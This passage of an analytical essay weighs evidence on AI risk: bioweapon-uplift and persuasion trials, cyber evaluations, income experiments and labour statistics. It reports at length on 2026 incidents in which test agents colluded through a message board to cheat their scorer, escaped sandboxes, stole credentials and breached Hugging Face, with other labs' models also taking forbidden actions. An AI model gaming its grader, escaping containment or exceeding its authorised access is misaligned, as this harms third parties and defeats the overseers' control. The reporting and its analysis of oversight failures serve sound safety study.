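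In the same model, the estimated uplift for completing all three core tasks was only 1.3, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the per-task uplift across the three tasks would suggest that AI nearly triples the chance of finishing them all. The chatbots gave usable instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and a novice who fails at assembly gains little from doing well on the other tasks.

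Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 50% chance of getting the materials, a 6% chance of doing the laboratory work and a 20% chance of spreading the result. The chance of completing all three steps is 0.6%. If AI helps only with the laboratory work, an uplift of 1.3 raises this to about 0.8%, and the low and high ends of the uplift range give 0.4% and 1.4%. The trial didn't test the other two steps, because Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and the materials. It also didn't measure how many people would attempt an attack.

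### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Whether the result still holds depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked *tacit knowledge* (skills learned through practice, such as recognising healthy cells by eye), a better chatbot might not help much. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which suggests they needed to watch someone do the work.

The chatbots may also have misled the participants. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the AI would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported that an analysis of the participants' conversations showed the chatbots often gave incorrect advice. They concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Models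 from 2026 gave more accurate advice, including the right DNA fragments and assembly method where a 2025 model had got both wrong.

This makes it risky to apply the 2025 result to current models. If bad advice caused many of the failures, better advice should prevent some of them. Lack of skill may also be less of a barrier than people assumed, since more than half of the group without AI learned to grow cells, a task that scientists usually learn from a mentor. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. Still, the 2025 trial is a reason not to assume that accurate answers from a model will lead to a completed experiment.

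Tests on a computer had already suggested a much larger uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. AI working alone often did better still, so the novices weren't getting as much out of the models as they could have. People may close some of that gap just by getting used to AI.

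Experts may be more dangerous users than novices. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, AI agents can now do some biological design work on their own, and experts can use them to test far more designs than before. The 2025 trial didn't cover this. One of its co-authors, writing for METR (2026), explains that trials with experts will be much harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success for work that has never been done.

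Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models. The first trial of this kind cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which developers launched four new leading models. Companies usually release a model days or weeks after finishing it, so they can't wait for such a trial to decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. The METR article proposes two trials a year to check whether quicker tests are still a good guide. Companies would build safeguards before any trial found a need for them, then tighten them if the results were bad. This works only if a company can reverse a release, which it can't do with open-weight models.

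### Counting steps in a simulated attack

Partial progress is easier to count in computer security. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it later also used to compare open and closed models. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, the first model to do so. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3.

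No attack was completed until April, but the step counts show that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway. They also show where attempts ended. If three of Mythos Preview's first ten attempts reached step 32 and the average was 22, the other seven stopped after about 18 steps on average. A defender could use such figures to see which obstacles still stop attacks.

Small improvements in per-step accuracy can greatly raise the chance of completing a long chain of steps. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finished 30% of the time would get each step right about 96.3% of the time, and raising that to 98.4% would double the completion rate to 60%. The real steps are not equally hard. Ten attempts is also a very small sample. With 3 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the rise from 3 to 6 successes might be partly luck.

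These tests compare models under fixed conditions but have no control group of human attackers, so they measure what a model can do, not how much it adds to what a criminal could already do. The simulated network also had no active defenders. Break-ins by AI agents at real organisations in 2026 provide some evidence of how models perform against defenders, but those events were uncontrolled.

### Persuasion and independent judgement

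Experiments on background conditions need a stand-in small enough to fit in a study, and for independent judgement researchers have used conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

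| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. They still trailed the AI in the same experiment by 4.1 points.

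Human debaters were as persuasive as the AI only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as a human. Normally it answered almost at once with nearly 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 54. The AI therefore made around 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when restricted. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people who read more false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up. This is probably more worrying for independent judgement than how far people's views shifted, since people who change their minds in response to good evidence are using their judgement well.

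In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7p more. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity.

Most of the effect wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People in the donation experiment got another chance to give after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect.

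A single conversation therefore does little lasting damage to anyone's independence. But a campaign could repeat the conversation every week or have it the day before a vote, and the experiments didn't test either. They also didn't test what happens when people hear from AI systems on both sides, which might cancel out the effects. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even then, the companies that build the systems could decide which positions the systems will argue for. This would concentrate influence in the companies even if every party could use the same AI.

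Participants were also paid to keep talking. A campaign would first have to hold a voter's attention for 14 minutes, which may be harder than changing the voter's mind.

### Cash and income

The largest recent American trial of a guaranteed income grew out of the belief of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that some form of basic income may be necessary as AI takes over jobs, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. For three years, the trial gave 1,000 people on low incomes in two states $1,000 a month with no conditions, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*).

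In the first version of the paper, from July 2024, people who got the larger payment worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours less per week than the control group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. Excluding the payments, their income was about $1,500 a year lower than the control group's. They received $11,400 a year more in payments, so they gave up about 13 cents of other income for each extra dollar and ended up nearly $10,000 a year ahead. Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients reported greater well-being in the first year but not afterwards. The payments had no significant effect on how many people got degrees, though younger recipients may have pursued more education.

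Advocates read the wider evidence more favourably. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviewed more than 40 American cash programmes and concluded that cash strengthens employment, based partly on substantial rises in full-time work in nearly 60% of them. But the review mixes randomised trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. Full-time work can also rise during a programme because the local economy is improving, which is why a trial needs a control group. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) more usefully compare pilots that published average effects on the share of people in work.

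These trials test whether people stop working when they receive extra income, a question poorly suited to a future with little work. Pathways to Work, a US government review of employment research, notes that 58% of the participants in Vivalt's trial had jobs. They also lived in a country whose government still needed workers and taxpayers, and their payments came from a research project that had promised them for three years. Nobody could cut off the payments to punish participants for protesting. OpenResearch, the organisation behind the trial, also planned to publish findings on political attitudes and behaviour, which could show whether people with more money vote or volunteer more.

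### AI as a mediator

AI might also help people make decisions together, an ability that many stabilising measures depend on. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote their view on a political question. The AI drafted statements that the whole group might accept, the members criticised the leading draft, and the AI revised it.

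In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred AI-written statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time. They rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased, and group members' views often moved closer together. The successful statements gave weight to minority objections as well as the majority's position. The results held in a virtual citizens' assembly drawn to represent the British population.

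The trial tested collective decision-making only up to the point of agreement. The groups had no budget to spend or law to pass, so nobody with power had a reason to ignore them or interfere. The persuasion experiments also make it unclear why members' views moved closer together. People may have understood one another better, or a fluent draft may have drawn them towards its wording. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could give some groups a mediator with a hidden slant and see whether the members notice.

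### What nobody can randomise

None of these experiments tests the central claim behind stabilising measures, that people keep political power only while the powerful need them. A direct test would have to make some countries economically independent of their people and leave others as they are, which would be grossly unethical. It would also be too small. Even a trial of all 195 or so countries would have only slightly more subjects than the biology trial, which was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds. Countries also trade, fight and copy one another, so the effects would spread to the untreated ones, and the results might take decades.

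A small trial of monthly payments cannot measure the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because that danger appears only when nearly everyone receives such payments at once. When 1,000 people receive them, the government's budget and its need for everyone else's work hardly change.

Researchers can still test some of the links. Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo where the government had collected almost no property tax. Tax collectors visited neighbourhoods chosen at random from a group of 356. People in the taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend public meetings with officials or submit an evaluation of the government. This supports one half of rentier state theory, that people who pay taxes demand more of a say. The other half, that governments listen because they need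 the money, is harder to test with a randomised experiment, but a trial could compare how officials respond to complaints from districts that supply more or less of their revenue.

Targeted measures are easier to test in experiments than measures that preserve social conditions, because a step in a pathway often involves one person or one machine, and researchers can repeat it hundreds of times. This makes targeted measures easier to improve, though it doesn't make them more effective, and it gives a funder a good reason to prefer them when the choice is otherwise close.

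There is also less evidence for targeted measures beyond the tested step. Hong and colleagues measured how often novices completed a set of tasks, which is very different from how often anyone starts an epidemic. Nobody can ethically run a trial with real attackers to find out how many would give up at a blocked step and how many would find another route.

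## What the incidents and broken commitments of 2026 show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and other developers have since disclosed unauthorised actions by their own models. Earlier in the year, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. These companies had targeted measures in place and commercial reasons to continue development, so their record is some evidence of how well such measures work under pressure.

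### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI said in an August technical report that it had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in *sandboxes*, isolated environments intended to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure everything the models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

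Researchers from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an improvised message board to help one another cheat. Within four hours they had a cheating method that worked on any task. They then spent days trying to make the results look legitimate, because they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this effort.

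The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, and said so publicly on 21 July.

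Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI maintained the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the test. In OpenAI's account, they went looking for the answers. Greenblatt found that the reason agents gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. This difference affects the fix, because a company can hide a test's answers fairly easily, but an agent that has learned to fool its grader may do so on other tasks too.

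The agents collected passwords and gained access because both helped them get a good score, which is the same mechanism Carlsmith's argument relies on. The damage was tiny compared with the trillion dollars of damage in his fourth premise. But the goal was also trivial, and nobody choosing it would have thought it dangerous.

### Two months of warnings

Someone had foreseen this pathway in outline, or OpenAI wouldn't have used sandboxes. It hadn't expected agents in separate sandboxes to coordinate, and it calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. Even so, it had several chances to stop them:

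- *May.* An agent tried to get around its network restrictions and failed. Others began leaving messages for one another, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access.
- *27 June.* A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.
- *4–7 July.* The agents' activity crashed a shared server. Staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and made repairs. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
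- *8 July.* Agents reached the internet again by a different route.

The isolation failed, but the monitoring worked at least twice before the attack. The next failure was in deciding whether to stop. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't grasp the significance of the message board in early July. Someone who favours stabilising measures would ask whether the on-call staff had the authority to halt an important test on ambiguous evidence, and whether anyone would have blamed them for a false alarm. Outsiders can't tell, because the investigators had agreed with OpenAI to study only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

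OpenAI's training contributed too. In some training tasks, the tools the model was supposed to use were missing or broken. Models that got around the problem by probing their surroundings were sometimes rewarded, which made them more likely to do it again. They had many reasons to try this in ExploitGym, where no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the ones discussed on the message board. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding an agent for reporting that it is stuck, would be a targeted measure that takes little effort.

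### Repairs at OpenAI and at Hugging Face

OpenAI shut down the family of research models, removed the shared server from the test environment, and began adding independent layers of isolation. It also expanded its use of software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of cheating or sabotage. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it.

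Extra layers of safeguards help less against a large group of agents than against one. Three independent layers that each stop 90% of attempts let through only one attempt in a thousand, but if 1,200 agents each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. A successful agent can then tell the others how it did it, so it matters a lot whether staff can stop the whole group after the first success.

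According to OpenAI, its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI tested the monitoring on an attack that it already understood and that it described as the result of a rare combination of events. In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training, set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. In October METR and Redwood Research announced that a pilot review had found several more weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but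 they hadn't verified the fixes.

Hugging Face had no warning that OpenAI's agents were coming, and its recovery relied on general preparedness. It closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. It found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the safeguards on commercial AI models couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out, so Hugging Face ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers to reconstruct about 17,600 logged events.

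A targeted safeguard hindered a defender, and a freely downloadable model helped. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience, though an attacker could have downloaded the same model. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted defenders, but this addresses the problem for only one company, after it had already been attacked.

### Breaches at other companies

Since July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have reported cases in which models under test took actions their developers hadn't planned or had forbidden, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. Some models reached the internet and entered other organisations' sites, so far without significant consequences. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three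 Anthropic models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and that a malicious software package one of them published ran on 15 systems.

Four companies reported similar failures within five months, but the disclosures may be more closely connected than the failures were. After OpenAI admitted that its models were behind the attack, other developers had a reason to search their own records, and some of what Anthropic found was months old. The timing does look like more than coincidence. If each company had an independent 20% chance of such a failure in that period, the chance of all four having one would be 0.16%.

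One possible shared cause is a contractor. Companies often hire outside specialists to test their models, and one specialist's mistake could affect several clients. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described other incidents, involving Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing contractor Irregular, as separate from the Hugging Face attack. A contractor can't explain that attack, because it began in OpenAI's own test environment. If a contractor did cause some of the other breaches, its clients could insist on better isolation or hire someone else, without changing the conditions under which the industry works.

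The companies also train their models in similar ways. OpenAI says that *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended, occurs in all current leading models. A model trained to succeed by almost any means may look for a way out of its sandbox, whichever company built it. This would be a technical fault shared by the companies, and they could reduce it by sharing a better training method.

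Of the possible explanations, competitive haste would matter most to the case for stabilising measures, because it could make companies careless about many dangers at once. The evidence for it is indirect. OpenAI's September pause lasted only 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but in that time its agents found ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. Since OpenAI found so much in 11 days, it could presumably have looked earlier. The delay might reflect pressure to keep up with rivals, but a company with no rivals could also overlook a danger it hadn't experienced.

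A broader investigation could help separate these explanations. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent researchers to trace such behaviour to the training that produced it and judge whether the planned fixes would work. To test whether haste played a part, the researchers would also need to know how many people were reviewing alerts, whether anyone had asked for more time, and which deadlines were approaching. A safety regulator would ask for these records after an industrial accident, but a company has little reason to volunteer them.

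Almost everything known about these cases comes from the companies themselves. The outside investigation was small. Three people worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and although they took no payment from OpenAI, nearly all their data covered a single week (METR, 2026). A company that searches its records carefully and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't, so these disclosures can't show which company is safest.

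The absence of a catastrophe is only mildly reassuring. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If these had been 100 independent cases, each with the same chance of causing a catastrophe, that chance could be as high as about 3% and still be consistent with seeing none. The true figure for 2026's models is probably far lower, because nobody has described how most of these intrusions could have killed anyone. But the models are changing quickly, so a harmless record this year is weak evidence of what a similar escape might do in three years.

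### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

A company can also remove a safeguard deliberately. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic had committed to pause if it lacked the safeguards its capability thresholds required, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

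Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped crossing a capability threshold would produce clear evidence of danger, which would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove the risk was high. Laboratory trials were too slow to settle the question. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels also seemed to be more than any single company could provide. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND's judgement that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

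Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. Whether it would depends on how much more dangerous the others become. In a hypothetical case where two companies each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, a pause by one lowers the total from about 4% to 2%. If the other company then takes over its customers and researchers, hurries, and becomes twice as dangerous, the pause achieves nothing. If the other becomes only slightly more dangerous, the pause still removes most of the first company's share of the risk. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

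The new policy keeps a conditional version of the promise. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing.

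Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, in a statement quoted by Firstpost. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the company had basically given up hard commitments in favour of arguments it finds reasonable. He welcomed the company's honesty and thought breaking a promise openly was better than quietly changing the policy just before a release.

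The critics argue that a targeted commitment lasts only as long as a company's incentives support it. Anthropic's own account largely fits this view. It kept its filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it says it could add at reasonable cost, and gave up the promise that might have forced it to stop. But the policy had already changed what the company built before it dropped that promise. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop the filters, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version.

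Anthropic has replaced the pledge with risk reports every three to six months and a list of safety goals, against which it grades itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October it met, almost three months early, its goal of building an automated system that finds ways past its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme. Goals like this are easier to keep than a promise to stop, partly because they don't require giving up revenue. They are also easy to revise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced version 3.0 after 37 days.

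### Companies that stopped anyway

Several companies held back in the second half of 2026 even though it cost them money, which the critics' reading would suggest is rare. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) covers the company's August pause and its classification of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, as its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes the restrictions that followed. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) covers the shelving of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic announced its own delay at the end of November.

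| Month | What the company held back | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack |
| September | OpenAI: Astra's strongest hacking functions, except for a small group of testers | No fixed end | A threshold in its safety framework |
| September | OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | An agent's access to the internet |
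| September | OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No fixed end | Internal safety tests |
| November | Anthropic: early training of its next model | Six weeks, possibly longer | Precaution, according to Anthropic |

OpenAI said its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. METR's earlier estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 89 days gives a rough sense of the loss. If a pause delays progress by exactly its own length, a company misses about 9% growth in task length during an 11-day pause and about 39% during a six-week pause. The actual loss is probably smaller, since researchers can do other useful work in the meantime.

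Only the restriction on Astra's hacking functions clearly followed from a threshold that OpenAI had set in advance. It is the best evidence here that a targeted rule can bind a company, although OpenAI itself wrote the rule, measured the model and chose the restriction. The two OpenAI pauses responded to things that had already gone wrong. They are evidence for Cappelen and colleagues' view that small accidents can win support for caution, at least for a few weeks.

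Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by incentives alone. The company had already dropped its general pledge to pause. It announced the delay 11 days after listing on the stock market, when its value had fallen from $2 trillion on the first day to about $1.3 trillion. It also paused the general release of new advanced models and moved technical staff to safety work. Perhaps its leaders were simply worried. But the Hugging Face attack had changed what customers, officials and employees expected, so caution may have become better for business than it was in February. A delay when there had been no recent scandal and a rival was about to overtake the company would be a more convincing test.

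### Attempts to change the incentives

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes an incentive that he believes already works, which he calls a "race to the top". When a researcher joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

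The race relies on the kind of bargaining power that Drago and Laine want everyone to keep, and it would weaken if AI took over most AI research. Mowshowitz raises a different objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, so Anthropic also has to race towards more powerful AI, which encourages others to do the same.

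Companies could instead agree to slow down together. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause that would include rival developers at a staff meeting in September. Such an agreement might be hard to reach. In the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the same month, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of development, and that the United States seek cooperation with China. Anthropic has committed to the first step and begun working with such evaluators.

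On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It may still make a difference, because a company that refuses to admit an auditor now has to explain why it broke a public promise to the president. But Anthropic's withdrawn pledge was also public, and although withdrawing it drew some criticism, it didn't prevent the company's stock market listing.

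The two leading proposals since then disagree about who should decide. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The main measure would be *perplexity*, which indicates how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the plan doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist has also admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI itself complains that a company that slows down can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same, so the lack of a clear way to check compliance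 is a serious gap.

Amodei wants a law under which government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their training or release. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, and the difference gives some idea of how much longer it thinks companies could wait if their rivals had to do the same. The company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

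American states have acted sooner. Anthropic names California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws that have started to require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Auditors and state officials can check a company's conduct against its published framework. But the company can still rewrite the framework when compliance becomes expensive, so an audit law would do more if it also set a minimum standard. States can also investigate after an incident. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and other attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents.

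Any such law would also need to cover models that companies use only internally. An inspector who examined OpenAI's products just before release would have had no reason to look at the research model that did most of the damage in July. Amodei's November proposals cover internal models, whereas Anthropic had previously advocated risk assessments for commercially released models.

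## What statistics on work, income and power show

Preserving governments' and companies' need for ordinary people is possible only while that need exists, so anyone who favours this approach has to know whether AI is already reducing it. Economic statistics provide some evidence, but officials designed most of them for other purposes, such as setting interest rates.

### Indicators of human influence

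Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking people's influence over the economy, culture and politics separately. The table lists their main suggestions, along with two common official measures.

| Indicator | What a change could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Money moving from workers to owners | How easily employers could replace the workers |
| AI's share of output | AI taking over paid work | Work that AI does very cheaply |
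| Major company decisions made mainly by AI | Managers giving up control | Managers who approve whatever AI recommends |
| AI spending that nobody supervises | AI systems directing resources | Whether owners could still stop them |
| Popular books, films and posts made mainly by AI | People losing their place in culture | Who chose the message |
| The complexity of laws | Laws that people can't follow without AI | Complexity that has nothing to do with AI |
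| Unemployment | People unable to find work | People who have stopped looking |
| Firms that use AI | How widely AI has spread | How much work it does in each firm |

AI's share of output is hard to measure. Suppose a company replaces a clerk who costs $50,000 a year with AI that costs $1,000. Workers' income falls by $50,000, but the AI supplier's sales rise by only $1,000, and the other $49,000 goes to the company's owners or customers. If statisticians measured AI's share by sales, it could look tiny even after AI had replaced most clerks. They could instead count what the work would have cost if people had done it, but they would have to guess that cost.

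Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how influence passes between systems, for example through AI's role in lobbying. They do not specify what level of any indicator should cause alarm.

### Labour's share of income

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) defines the labour share as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation, including benefits. The figure covers businesses outside farming, which produce about 76% of American GDP, and leaves out government and non-profit organisations. The Bureau estimates what the self-employed earn for their work by assuming they make as much per hour as employees in the same sector.

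The share was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The Bureau earlier put the second quarter at 52.8%, so it has presumably revised that figure upwards.

Most of the decline in US workers' share of national income came before modern AI. The share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It was still 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*), so at least 60% of the fall since 2000 had happened by the 2010s. *Can productivity boom lift US workers' record low share of GDP?* (McGeever) lists three older causes: workers' weaker bargaining power, technological change and globalisation. An economist quoted in *Workers' share of America's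 income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) thinks that even the recent productivity gains predate AI.

The latest drop also has a simpler explanation than automation. Labour's share equals the labour cost of a unit of output divided by its price. In the second quarter, labour costs per unit rose at an annual rate of 1.3%, while prices rose at 7.0%. In three months, those two rates alone would lower the share from 53.6% to 52.9%, the figure the Bureau first reported. Hours worked rose slightly, and prices can rise faster than pay without AI replacing anybody.

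A broader measure shows a similar decline. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits are on course to make up less than half of national income this year, for the first time since at least 1929.

These figures complicate the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who used a different dataset and described labour's share as remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century. In the Bureau's series it has fallen by 13 points since 1960, yet Americans kept the vote and their public pensions throughout. Either the fall was too small to matter politically, or labour's share is a poor measure of political influence.

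Workers' share of income is probably a poor measure of their bargaining power. That power depends on how much would stop without them, which can stay the same while their share of income rises or falls. Pilots' pay, for example, is a modest part of an airline's costs, but the planes don't fly if the pilots strike.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most striking recent change is in the hiring of young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied records from ADP, which handles pay for over 26 million American workers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They ranked occupations by the extent to which language models could do the tasks involved and divided them into five groups.

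Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the others (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). The shortfall was 15% in the data to July 2025.

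Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people for exposed jobs rather than dismissing more of those they had. Basic salaries followed similar trends in exposed and less exposed jobs, though the records leave out bonuses and company shares.

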